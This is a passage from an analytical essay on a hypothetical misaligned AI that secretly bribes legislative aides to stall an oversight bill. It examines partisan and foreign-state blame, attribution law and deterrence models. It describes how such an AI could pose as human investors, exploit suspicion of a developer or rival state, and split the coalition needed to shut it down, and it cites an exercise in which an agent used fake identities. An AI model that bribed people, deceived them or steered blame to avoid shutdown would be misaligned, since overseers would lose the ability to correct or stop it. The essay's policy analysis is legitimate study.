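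An opposition party could use the same facts to attack the government's cyber defences. A public website may have been directing visitors to data that ministers later described as non-public, and a warning had gone unread for a day and a half. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, cites a 2025 audit that found Services Australia relied on several ageing computer systems. The minister responsible tabled the emails at the request of Fatima Payman, a senator who had left Labor in 2024.

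But such an attack would be about competence, and a politician could make it while also criticizing OpenAI. They could say that the company reported the breach too late and that the government had left the portal exposed, and then vote for stricter rules on AI, without having to defend a colleague who had taken money.

If the agent had instead paid a Labor staff member for the files, Albanese's anger at OpenAI would have looked self-serving. His opponents could have called his account of an AI that wouldn't take no for an answer an excuse for his own party. The technical doubts would also have become partisan, because Labor's supporters would have had reason to argue that the files were public anyway, and its opponents to insist that they were secret.

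### If all the recipients belonged to one party

Suppose everyone the consultancy paid had ties to Party A, which holds 52 of the legislature's 100 seats to Party B's 48. Party B's leaders would have a simple story, that the lab bought Party A to stop the oversight bill. This story would fit the account trail and any donations the lab's executives had made to Party A.

Party A's leaders could deny that anyone took a bribe, as the party did in the Catalan experiment. They could also say that an AI had deceived some junior staff. If the AI had acted alone, this would be close to the truth, but the public would hear it as an excuse. Independent examiners who found no order from the lab's managers would then seem to be helping Party A, and many of Party B's supporters would trust them less.

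Party A's choice of defence would greatly affect the chances of stopping the AI. Suppose a law to shut it down needs 60 votes. If Party A's leaders said the whole affair was invented, they could hardly vote to shut down an AI for making the payments. Even if every member of Party B supported the law and a tenth of Party A's members defied their leaders, it would get only 53 votes. If the leaders admitted the payments and blamed the AI, they would have a selfish reason to support a shutdown, since it would draw attention away from their aides. Party B might call this a diversion, but it would have trouble justifying a vote against the law.

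A party sometimes punishes its own members when the evidence is good enough. In the Abscam investigation, which began in 1978, FBI agents posing as representatives of an invented Arab sheikh offered bribes to members of Congress and filmed the meetings. Juries convicted seven members, six of them Democrats. The House, which the Democrats controlled, still voted 376 to 30 in 1980 to expel one of the six, Michael Myers. The films made it hard to claim that opponents had made the story up.

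The politicians could be guilty of taking bribes even though the sheikh did not exist. Both parties in the consultancy case could likewise agree to punish the aides without agreeing on who had paid them. That would be fair to the aides' employers and to the public, but it would do nothing about the AI.

### If both parties had recipients

If the consultancy had paid aides in both parties, neither party could blame the other without drawing attention to its own staff. The slogan "The lab bought them" would also be less useful, because "them" would include both parties. The law to shut down the AI could then pass without enthusiastic support. If two thirds of each party voted for it, it would get 66 votes, 13 more than if all of Party B and a tenth of Party A did.

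Something like this happened in Britain in May 2009, when the *Daily Telegraph* began publishing details of improper expenses claims by members of parliament from all the main parties. By late July, Parliament had passed a law creating an independent body to control expenses. That scandal was easier to resolve than covert bribery by an AI might be, because everyone knew who had made the claims and the new body did not put either main party at a disadvantage. Shutting down a widely used AI could hurt one party's voters or donors much more than the other's.

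Leaders of both parties could also protect themselves by agreeing to a short inquiry and a modest fine for the lab. Voters might let them if they concluded that all politicians were corrupt and punishing any of them was pointless. Muñoz and colleagues tried to test this with the story about earlier mayors. The test failed because 70% of the participants who read that the earlier mayors had been honest still said that corruption in the town affected several parties, so the two groups held much the same beliefs. The experiment therefore can't show whether a cross-party scandal makes voters angrier or more resigned.

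A joint statement by the leaders would probably help most when the public knew little about the AI. In an experiment by Berinsky, covered in the review of party-label experiments, 4,019 Americans read about a possible military intervention in South Korea. Support was 12 to 22 points higher on a 100-point scale when both parties backed the intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties moved support by only 5 to 12 points. But in the review's own two experiments, where more than 6,000 Americans read detailed articles about health policy, the content of the policy mattered more than which party supported it. People who had read a thorough account of what the AI had done might therefore rely less on their leaders' agreement.

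The order of the revelations could undo much of this. If the newspaper named Party A's aides in March and Party B's in May, Party A's leaders might spend two months calling the story a smear while Party B's leaders accused the lab of bribing Party A's aides. By May, both parties would have public positions to defend. Party B's leaders would have to argue that the lab had bribed Party A's aides but an AI had tricked their own, or admit that they had been wrong about the lab. If the newspaper published every name on the same day, neither party would have time to commit to a theory that blamed only the other.

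## When a rival state is blamed

Politicians of both parties may find it convenient to blame a foreign government because it has no domestic voters to offend. They might also be right. In the consultancy case, the money came through a shell company in a rival state, and the investigator initially thought that state was the most likely culprit. But if the AI had acted alone, the country could confront a government whose help it needed to stop the AI.

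### Why a foreign government is an easy suspect

Governments do secretly pay people in other countries. In September 2026, US prosecutors charged several people over a network that allegedly worked for Russian intelligence, tracked dissidents and coordinated attacks on infrastructure in Europe. Pitsuriak reports in *The US accused Russian agents of preparing contract killings and terrorist attacks* that the network allegedly recruited a Venezuelan living in the United States to kill a Russian dissident. A reader used to such stories will find it plausible that a foreign government paid some legislative aides.

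The shell company in the rival state is fairly weak evidence of that state's involvement, though many people will take it as proof. In many countries, anyone can register a company through an agent without visiting, and a careful intelligence service has reason to send its money through another country. Suppose a government running such a scheme would use a company on its own territory one time in five, and an AI looking for a discreet way to move money would pick that country one time in ten. Finding the shell company would then only double the odds that the rival state, rather than the AI, was responsible. The evidence would be much stronger if the company had also paid people whom investigators already knew to be that state's agents.

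People can also wrongly infer who used a tool from where it was made. In December 2026, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex, an AI hacking tool, to break into government systems. A Chinese engineer had released Artex that summer to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. But by early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, so many others could have been using it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that an FBI alert about Artex didn't link the tool to these breaches or attribute them to China. Microsoft had separately found a China-aligned group using Artex against hundreds of organisations, which makes Chinese involvement more plausible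 but doesn't establish who broke into the agencies. The officials may have better evidence they haven't published.

The accused government's denial helps as little as the lab's, because a guilty government would make it too. China's embassy in Washington said that the country opposes hacking and objected to smears, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. A government could make its denial more convincing by opening the shell company's bank records to foreign investigators. But an innocent government might also refuse, either because it doesn't let foreign police examine its banks or because the records would expose an unrelated secret, and the public abroad would see the refusal as a sign of guilt.

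The government making the accusation may not be neutral either, especially if it has invested in the lab. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. To act against the developer, the players would have had to admit a failure of oversight and accept the consequences of turning on a strategic asset. They also had to rely on the developer's assessment of the risks because they had no trustworthy way to make their own. The players did not have to choose between blaming the developer and blaming a foreign government, but ministers in that position would probably be glad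 to hear that a foreign government was responsible.

### Tenet Media and the investor who did not exist

In September 2024, the US Justice Department charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register. The department's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* alleges that they spent nearly $10 million on an online video company in Tennessee, which reporters soon identified as Tenet Media.

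The scheme prosecutors describe resembles the consultancy case in several ways. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, the RT employees used fake personas and foreign shell companies. Byline Times (2024) reported that the companies were in countries such as Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and that the paperwork described the money as payment for electronics. The payments therefore did not lead directly back to Russia. The money supposedly came from Eduard Grigoriann, a rich European investor whom prosecutors say the schemers invented. The consultancy's director likewise knew her investors' group only through email.

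According to CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions*, Tenet agreed to pay one commentator $400,000 a month and a $100,000 signing bonus for four videos a week, and a second commentator $100,000 per video. One of the RT employees worked at Tenet as an "outside editor", reading its internal messages and editing its content without disclosing who employed him.

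The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, named six commentators Tenet had paid, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson. Federal officials described the influencers as unwitting, according to Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024), and the indictment did not charge them. Pool, Rubin and Johnson said publicly that they had not known about any Russian money and were victims of the scheme. Pool added that nobody else had controlled what he said on his show.

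The commentators could accept the government's account because it cleared them and protected their reputations by saying Russia had tricked them. Aides who had taken bribes would have a similar motive to blame a rival state, though they would still have to explain why they took money for delaying a bill.

The Biden administration presented the case as part of a wider Russian effort to influence the coming presidential election, and on the same day imposed sanctions on RT's editor-in-chief and several of her colleagues. Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate, accused the Justice Department of reviving the "Russia hoax" to help his opponent. RT replied to reporters with jokes.

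The case is not quite bribery, because the commentators held no public office and an American may make videos for a foreign government if the people involved register and disclose it. Both RT employees were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, so a trial to test the evidence was unlikely. If the allegations are true, though, they show that a government could pay well-known people for about a year while hiding behind an imaginary investor.

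A misaligned AI could also have done much of this, including inventing the investor and sending instructions to the staff. It would have had more trouble faking the link to two identifiable RT employees. Investigators trying to learn whether a government paid the aides should therefore look for named officials and their instructions, which are better evidence than fake names or foreign bank accounts.

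### Whether a foreign culprit would unite the parties

In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) ran experiments on how Americans react when they learn that a foreign power has intervened in a US election. Even modest forms of intervention divided people by party. Participants were more likely to condemn the intervention, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation if the foreign power had sided with the opposing party than if it had helped their own. Participants rejected a military response even when their own party was the target.

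Politicians can be divided in the same way. Tomz and Weeks (2019), in *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, recall that President Trump told ABC News he might accept information about his opponents from a foreign government, saying "It's not interference," and that Democrats in Congress reacted swiftly.

If everyone the consultancy paid had ties to Party A, Party B's supporters would probably want to punish the rival state more than Party A's supporters would. The difference might be smaller than in the election experiments, because the bribes delayed a bill and did not directly help Party A win votes. It might disappear if the consultancy had paid aides in both parties, since neither side could then see the rival state as its opponents' ally.

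The two parties could also disagree about whether the foreign government was guilty. Someone who is 60% sure that the rival state paid the aides has reason to want milder retaliation than someone who is certain. Party A's leaders could therefore oppose sanctions without defending the rival state, by saying that the evidence wasn't good enough. In the consultancy case, that objection would be reasonable. But Party B's leaders would see it as an excuse, particularly if Party A's leaders had accepted weaker evidence in an earlier scandal.

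Tomz and Weeks conclude that electoral interference can divide and weaken a country without provoking the public demand for retaliation that a military attack usually would. Covert bribery would probably have a similar effect, because it is also a secret attempt at influence that kills nobody. It's less clear whether the finding applies outside the United States. In later work on candidates who seek foreign help, Tomz and Weeks ask whether polarisation makes Americans unusually tolerant of such help.

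### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Officials, not voters, decide how to respond to a foreign attack, and officials responding to one that killed people might be less restrained. RAND, an American research organisation, tested how officials might reason in an exercise where AI agents were responsible for an attack but the players did not know it at first.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 participants, who played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

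In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on the United States has targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people have died. Other countries report similar attacks. The participants must advise the president although nobody knows who is behind the attacks.

The second turn takes place a week later. The participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world, and have begun taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

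Every group spent part of the first turn discussing who was responsible, because their advice depended on it. Participants said that if China had launched the attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

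Participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for deep cooperation against an AI operating in both countries. Waiting for better evidence was also unattractive, because the attackers might strike again. Participants said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action.

Even after learning the truth, participants worried that China or another state might take advantage of the crisis, and wanted ways to deter this. In the second turn, all four groups also considered international cooperation vital, including with China, but thought it would be hard to arrange in time. All four wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many participants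 thought that by then an effective response might be nearly impossible.

A tabletop exercise like this is good for finding out which facts experienced people consider important in a situation nobody has faced. Four groups with different members all made their advice depend on who was responsible, which is decent evidence that real officials would too. The exercise does not show how often officials would blame the wrong country. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants suspected China. Participants favoured the mobilisation on the assumption that China was guilty, so it is unclear whether any group would have mobilised on suspicion alone.

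All the participants played Americans, so the exercise also can't show how China's leaders would have responded to an accusation or an offer of help. RAND also made the correction unrealistically easy. The participants learned in a briefing that AI agents were responsible, and they had no reason to doubt it because it came from the people who wrote the scenario. Real officials might hear it from the lab whose AI was involved, or from an intelligence agency that one party distrusts. They would also have spent the previous week making plans against China and perhaps announcing some of them.

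The results carry over to bribery only in part. Few governments would call payments to legislative aides an act of war, and no deaths would force them to decide within days. The real accusations over Artex were serious because they involved systems connected with the FBI and CIA, but the reaction was mild. "We spy on China, they spy on us," Trump told Fox News, according to Gulf News. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, urged the administration to rebuild the US cybersecurity agency. China's embassy called for more international cooperation on cybersecurity in the same statement that denied the accusations. Governments are used to accusing each other of spying while doing business together, and they might treat bribery similarly.

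Even so, a government could easily keep trading with a rival it suspected of bribery and still refuse the cooperation needed to stop the AI. Investigators in the two countries might have to exchange bank records, the AI's logs and their methods for recognising its accounts. If the rival state had directed the bribes, sharing these would show it what investigators knew and how to avoid detection next time. The officials in the European exercises faced a similar problem when they debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries.

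### When the law treats an act as a state's own

Holding a state legally responsible takes more than suspicion. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its articles on state responsibility. Under these rules, a state is responsible if an act or a failure to act counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles do not mention AI, so how a court would apply them to an AI agent that bribes someone is partly guesswork.

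Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as a ministry or an intelligence service. Whatever they do in their official capacity counts as an act of the state, regardless of the official's rank. Article 5 extends this to other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when they are exercising it. Under Article 7, the conduct still counts if the official or body exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions.

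The conduct of private people, by contrast, counts as the state's under Article 8 only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on how much control this takes is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), about the contras, rebels whom the United States supported against Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support, but not for everything the contras did, because their dependence on American help was not enough to make their acts attributable to the United States.

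An international criminal tribunal applied a looser test in the *Tadić* case (1999), which concerned Yugoslavia's control over Bosnian Serb forces. It required only "overall control" of an armed group, though this still meant helping to plan and supervise military operations as well as paying for them. The Commission noted that the tribunal was deciding the guilt of individuals, not the responsibility of states, and the International Court of Justice kept to its stricter test in 2007. Under either test, a foreign government that had only given money to the people running the AI would not automatically be responsible for the bribes.

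| What investigators establish | Do the bribes count as the rival state's act? |
|---|---|
| An intelligence officer used the AI to order the payments | Yes, as the act of a state organ |
| The state instructed a private group to pay the aides | Yes, because the group acted on its instructions |
| The state funded a private group, which decided to pay bribes | Probably not, without more control |
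| The state's own AI paid bribes against its operators' instructions | Unsettled |
| A private company in the state built or hosted the AI | Not for that reason alone |
| The state later acknowledged the payments and adopted them as its own | Yes, to the extent that it did so |

The location of a company or a server does not make a state responsible for what happens there. *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* explains that a state generally answers for public authorities but not for private actors. An AI built by a private lab is even harder to fit into Article 8, which refers to a "person or group of persons". If the AI had acted alone, a court would face the same problem as prosecutors under bribery law, because there would be no human user whose conduct it could connect to the state.

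The unsettled case in the table would arise if, for example, the rival state's intelligence service ran an AI agent to collect public information about foreign legislatures, and the agent began bribing aides although its operators had forbidden it to contact anyone. A state is responsible for officials who disobey orders, so a court might also hold it responsible for an AI agent that does. The state could reply that software is neither an official nor an organ of the state. No court appears to have decided the point. The rival state could therefore be legally responsible even if the AI acted autonomously.

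A state can also be at fault for doing nothing. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. If the rival state's officials had known what the shell company was for and left it alone, the aides' country could complain about that inaction, but the bribes themselves would still not count as the rival state's act.

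Proof that a foreign government ordered the bribes might not settle the legal case, because the bribery would also have to breach an international obligation. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. Lawyers could argue that a bribe persuades without coercing, or that secretly buying a legislature's decisions is coercive because it deprives the country of a free choice.

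The law does make a false accusation risky for the accuser. A state may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be unlawful, against a state that has wronged it. If the accused state turns out to be innocent, the accuser has itself broken the law. But many other responses, such as expelling diplomats or refusing visas, are usually lawful whoever is guilty, so the law would do little to stop a quarrel from starting. Most voters would never hear about Article 8, only phrases like "state-linked" and "state-backed", which can describe anything from a direct order to an official who looked away.

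### If the rival state did direct the bribes

Nothing so far shows that the rival-state reading is false. Intelligence services often work through people they can disown, and an AI would suit them well because police can't offer it a lighter sentence for testifying against its employers. A government that had directed the bribes would welcome foreign experts explaining that AI agents sometimes act on their own.

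If a guilty state were treated as innocent, it could keep paying the aides through another channel, and its officials would learn that such schemes go unpunished. Shutting down the AI would remove one of the state's tools but leave the people who chose the targets in place.

A simple calculation shows how these costs affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the rival state directed the bribes, A the harm from punishing it if it is innocent, and B the harm from leaving it unpunished if it is guilty. Punishing the state then does less expected harm than leaving it alone if

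p × B > (1 − p) × A, or equivalently p > A / (A + B)

If punishing an innocent state and letting a guilty one off are equally harmful, punishment makes sense only when p, the probability of guilt, is above 50%. If letting a guilty state off is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%. The investigator in the consultancy case estimated a 12.5% probability that the rival state was guilty after tracing the lab's accounts, which would justify punishment under the 10% threshold. Her estimate fell to about 3%, too low under either threshold, after independent examiners checked the logs and found no human instruction.

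The answer changes if punishing an innocent state would end its cooperation against an AI that is still paying bribes. If that mistake is nine times as harmful as leaving a guilty state unpunished, sanctions are justified only when p, the probability that the state is guilty, exceeds 90%. Officials who agree on all the evidence could still disagree about sanctions because they disagree about how dangerous the AI is. The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out milder choices, such as freezing the shell company's assets and waiting for its bank records before accusing anyone.

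A rival state and an AI could also both be at fault. The state might have started the scheme and lost control of it, or it might have believed it was using an AI that was in fact pursuing its own aims. Even when people chose the targets, it can be hard to tell how much an AI decided for itself. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes how experts disagreed about this after the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If both were at fault, sanctions alone would leave the AI running, while only shutting down the AI would leave the officials free to try again with another system.

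Other favours could help to identify a foreign government, just as a payment to hide a copy of the model would be evidence against the AI. If the consultancy had also asked the aides for the schedule of a naval exercise or the names of exiled dissidents, the rival state would be a much stronger suspect, because an AI trying to avoid oversight would have little use for either.

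## Whether misplaced blame breaks up the opposition, and what the AI gains

After the bribery is exposed, one camp may want to prosecute the lab's managers, another to punish a foreign government, and a third to switch off the AI. If the AI acted alone, it can keep running until the third camp finds enough allies. Economists have studied a similar problem with dictators whom almost everyone wants to remove.

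### A ruler who keeps two groups apart

A kleptocrat is a ruler who takes the country's wealth for himself. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, ask how such a ruler stays in power when most people would be better off without him. In their model, two groups of producers pay him taxes and can remove him only by acting together. One group must first propose removing him, and before the other group answers, he can raise taxes on the first and offer the proceeds to the second. If the second group accepts, he stays in power, and the first is worse off than if it had kept quiet.

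Suppose, with invented numbers, that farmers and traders each lose 10 a year to the ruler, and the farmers propose to remove him. He triples the farmers' taxes to 30, adds 30 from the country's oil revenue, and offers the traders the whole 60 not to join them. If the traders value each year's income at 80% of the previous year's, keeping an extra 10 a year for ever is worth 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 to them, so they would take the 60. The farmers foresee this, so they never make the proposal and the ruler never has to pay. More patient traders, who used 90% instead of 80%, would value removing him at 100 and would help the farmers do it. Acemoglu and colleagues accordingly find that kleptocrats survive more easily when their opponents are shortsighted, and when foreign aid or natural resources give them more money for bribes.

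An AI that pays bribes in secret can't copy this strategy, because several steps require everyone to know who the ruler is. The farmers need to know whom to remove. The traders need to know that the same man takes 10 a year from them. Both groups also have to expect his counter-offer, since the farmers keep quiet only because they fear it, and they couldn't fear an offer from a ruler they had never heard of.

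Hiding does make it easier for the ruler to keep the traders from joining the farmers. If the traders thought a foreign company was taking their money, they would turn down the farmers' proposal without any payment from the ruler. The AI in the consultancy case could likewise benefit from people who blame the lab or the rival state, without having to buy them off. The original model would become relevant again once most people accepted that the AI was responsible. A bloc whose members earned their living from the AI's services might then vote to keep it, and other blocs might expect this and never call the vote.

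### Three blocs and one shutdown

Suppose three blocs have political weights of 40, 35 and 25, and shutting down the AI requires a combined weight of 60. The first bloc blames the developer and wants fines, the second blames the rival state and wants sanctions, and the third blames the AI and wants it shut down. The shutdown fails because only the third bloc supports it. If the first bloc still blamed the developer but wanted a shutdown instead of fines, the combined weight would be 65 and the shutdown would succeed, even though a majority would still be wrong about who paid the bribes.

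| What the blocs believe and demand | Weight behind a shutdown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each blames a different culprit, and only the third wants a shutdown | 25 | Fails |
| The first blames the developer but wants a shutdown | 65 | Succeeds |
| The second blames the rival state but wants a shutdown | 60 | Just succeeds |
| All three blame the AI, but the first two depend on it and refuse | 25 | Fails |

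The last row has the same result as the first, even though everyone in it correctly blames the AI. The outcome of a vote on shutting down the AI therefore depends more on the remedies people demand than on whom they blame.

Real blocs are rarely unanimous. If a, b and c are the shares of the three blocs that support a shutdown, the total weight behind it is

40a + 35b + 25c

When the whole third bloc supports it, c is 1 and the other two blocs have to supply 35. If all 35 came from the first bloc, 87.5% of its members would have to agree, which would be hard to achieve because they think the real criminals are the lab's managers. If the supporters came from both blocs, about 47% of each would be enough. Campaigners for a shutdown would probably do better to look for the more cautious people in both blocs than to try to convert all of one.

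The formula doesn't include whom people blame, but this affects a, b and c. People who blame the developer may be fairly easy to persuade to support switching off the AI, since that also costs the developer money. Those who blame the rival state might refuse because they see the developer as a national asset.

A law could also combine remedies. One that both fined the lab and shut down the AI could keep the support of the first and third blocs, for a total of 65, even if the second voted against it. Adding sanctions might attract the second bloc, but it could also drive away members of the first who thought the foreign government was innocent.

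A coalition like this might not last. If a court convicted the lab's managers, much of the first bloc could consider the problem solved and vote to switch the AI on again, which would reduce the weight behind the shutdown to 25 again. Keeping the AI off for years probably requires most people to believe that the AI itself is dangerous.

The arithmetic applies better to a legislature than to a group of countries. If the AI could move to any country that let it run, every country able to host it would have to cooperate, and a weight of 65 might achieve little. Blaming the rival state would do the most damage to this kind of cooperation. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, officials thought they could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help against an AI.

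### Why a crowd of suspects weakens deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to punish it, and it works less well when the victim can't tell whom to punish. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, one defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of whom gets the chance to attack. The defender then sees a clue, which may be misleading, and decides whether to punish anyone. She gains something if she punishes the guilty party and loses something if she punishes an innocent one.

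An attacker in this model attacks if the benefit exceeds a cutoff, x\*. If punishment would cost the attacker 1, the cutoff is

x\* = Σ [P(clue | attack) − P(clue | no attack)] × P(punished | clue)

where Σ means adding this up over every possible clue. In other words, x\* is how much attacking raises the attacker's own chance of punishment. If the defender always knew who had done it, attacking would raise that chance from 0 to 1, and only an attacker who gained more than the full cost of punishment would go ahead. Suppose instead that a clue pointing to the attacker turns up after 60% of its attacks, that the same clue turns up 10% of the time when nobody has attacked, and that the defender always punishes when she sees it. The cutoff falls to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the attacker now goes ahead for half the benefit.

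The main result of Baliga and colleagues is about how the suspects affect one another. If false alarms never happen, the probability that suspect i is guilty once a clue has appeared is

P(i guilty | clue) = pᵢπᵢ / Σ pⱼπⱼ

where pᵢ is how likely i is to attack when it can, πᵢ is how likely i's attack is to produce this clue, and the sum covers all the suspects. This is Bayes' rule again. Because each suspect's probability is a share of a total, a suspect who attacks more often makes all the others look less guilty. The defender then punishes the others less often, and they attack more often too.

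Suppose a rival state pays bribes in 50% of the cases where it could, an AI does so in 20%, and their bribes would leave the same clue. When the clue appears, the AI's share of the suspicion is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. If the rival state starts bribing in 80% of cases, the AI's share falls to 0.2 / 1.0, or 20%. A government willing to act on a suspicion above 25% would have punished the AI before the change but would leave it alone afterwards, even though the AI had done nothing differently. An AI that noticed this could bribe somewhat more often without being punished. Doing so would raise suspicion of it again, which limits the increase. Baliga and colleagues prove that this process always settles at a single outcome, in which every suspect bribes at least as often as before.

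Companies and governments that pay bribes can also falsely blame an AI. The incidents of 2026 made it more believable that an AI would act on its own, and each real case of AI misbehavior could make this false excuse more convincing.

Better detective work doesn't always help. In one of their examples, the United States suspects North Korea whenever an attack comes from a North Korean server, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. American investigators then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, though they find it after only one attack in four. When they don't find it, they suspect a false alarm and become less willing to respond, so North Korea attacks a third of the time instead. Something similar could happen with bribery. If investigators expected a guilty AI to have paid someone to hide a copy of it, they might too readily clear an AI that hadn't done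 so.

### How far the deterrence model fits an AI

The model is theoretical, and real cases only illustrate it. Its attackers weigh costs and benefits and dislike punishment. An AI that did not mind being shut down, or did not know that a shutdown was likely, would behave the same way no matter who else was suspected.

A more serious problem is that in the model, punishing one suspect has no effect on the others. In practice, a developer under prosecution may have to switch its AI off. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people would blame the AI, a 50% chance that they would blame the developer and a 30% chance that they would blame the rival state. If blaming the AI always led to its shutdown, blaming the developer did so 40% of the time and blaming the rival state never did, the AI's chance of being shut down would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 40%. If the chance of blame fell to 10% for the developer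 and rose to 70% for the rival state, the chance of a shutdown would drop to 24%. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore gain less from suspicion of its own developer than from suspicion of almost anyone else.

Governments could reduce this gain by deciding before any scandal that they would suspend every AI system that had handled covert bribes, whoever ordered them. The AI's chance of a shutdown would then no longer depend on whom people blamed. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who commits to a policy in advance can make every attacker attack less. They also warn that the defender shouldn't just promise harsher punishment after every incident, and may do better to hold back when the clues are especially ambiguous. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they add that hitting back hard at every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a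 much larger conflict. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by also signaling its ability to retaliate.

Suspending an AI for a few weeks does less harm than attacking a country, so a mistake would be easier to undo. But a strict rule would give dishonest competitors a reason to make a rival lab's AI look guilty, and every false alarm would harm the hospitals or banks that relied on the system.

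### Confusion that nobody planned

An AI can benefit from a quarrel without having wanted one. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Defense Department discovered that someone was breaking into its computers through Abu Dhabi. Investigators first attributed the attacks to Iraq, and the government even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. It's very unlikely that the teenagers wanted the Pentagon to blame Saddam Hussein; American officials suspected Iraq because they already had it in mind.

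American authorities say that Russia's military intelligence agency carried out the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, using North Korean internet addresses so that suspicion would fall on North Korea. Baliga and colleagues extended their model to cover an attacker who can imitate others, and found that suspects with an aggressive reputation are the most attractive to imitate. Investigators should therefore take extra care in checking evidence that points to the government everybody already suspected.

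An AI that seeks confusion about who is to blame might stop if that confusion no longer protected it, but one that had merely picked the cheapest bank would carry on, so the two cases call for different responses. The difference hardly matters to the coalition of blocs, since its votes are split just as much either way.

Misleading trails could become more common among successful schemes even if no AI intends to mislead anyone. Suppose AIs run 100 bribery schemes, 30 of which happen to leave a trail that points to somebody else. Each year investigators stop 60% of the schemes with a plain trail but only 20% of those with a misleading one. After two years, about 11 schemes with a plain trail and 19 with a misleading one would still be running. Nearly two thirds of the remaining schemes would then point to the wrong culprit, up from 30% at the start, and an observer could easily conclude that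 the AIs had planned this.

To show that an AI intended someone else to take the blame, investigators would need more than proof that it hid its own role, because anyone who pays bribes does that. They might find the intention in its recorded reasoning, or find that it accepted extra cost and risk for an arrangement whose only use was to implicate someone. In AISI's exercise, the Mythos 5 agent used fake identities to deliberately deceive others about who was acting, but there's no sign that it tried to make a real company or government look guilty.

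### Recruits who are wrong about their employer

Intelligence services sometimes recruit people by pretending to work for someone else, a practice called false-flag recruitment. This is the closest human precedent for an AI whose helpers think their client is human.

The best-known recent allegation is also hard to verify. Perry (2012), in *Foreign Policy*, reported that officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as CIA officers in 2007 and 2008 to recruit members of Jundallah, a militant group based in Pakistan that attacked targets in Iran. They allegedly carried American passports and large amounts of US dollars, and held some of the meetings in London. Journalists at the time accused the CIA of secretly supporting Jundallah. According to Perry, American officials investigated those claims and rejected them in internal memos, which also described the Israeli operation.

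Perry relied on six anonymous intelligence officers, two serving and four retired. One of the serving officers had read the memos, but Perry doesn't claim to have seen them himself. The CIA, the White House and Mossad did not respond before publication. A senior Israeli official later called the story "absolute nonsense", according to The Forward's *Israel Denies CIA Impersonation Report*, which adds that Israel rarely comments on reports about Mossad but feared that silence would revive old tensions with American intelligence. Israel would have had that fear whether the story was true or false, so the denial is weak evidence that it was false. Ynetnews pointed out that Perry had been an unofficial adviser to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, which may have affected how some readers judged him but doesn't show that his sources were wrong.

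*Foreign Policy's "False Flag"*, a critical post on the blog emptywheel, objects that Perry never explains whom the operation was supposed to deceive, or why. If the aim was only to persuade militants who would work for Americans but not for Israelis, the public suspicion of the CIA was a side effect. An AI could likewise pose as a human client only to get people's cooperation, since many who would do a favour for a group of investors would refuse to do one for a piece of software. Any blame that fell on someone else would then also be a side effect.

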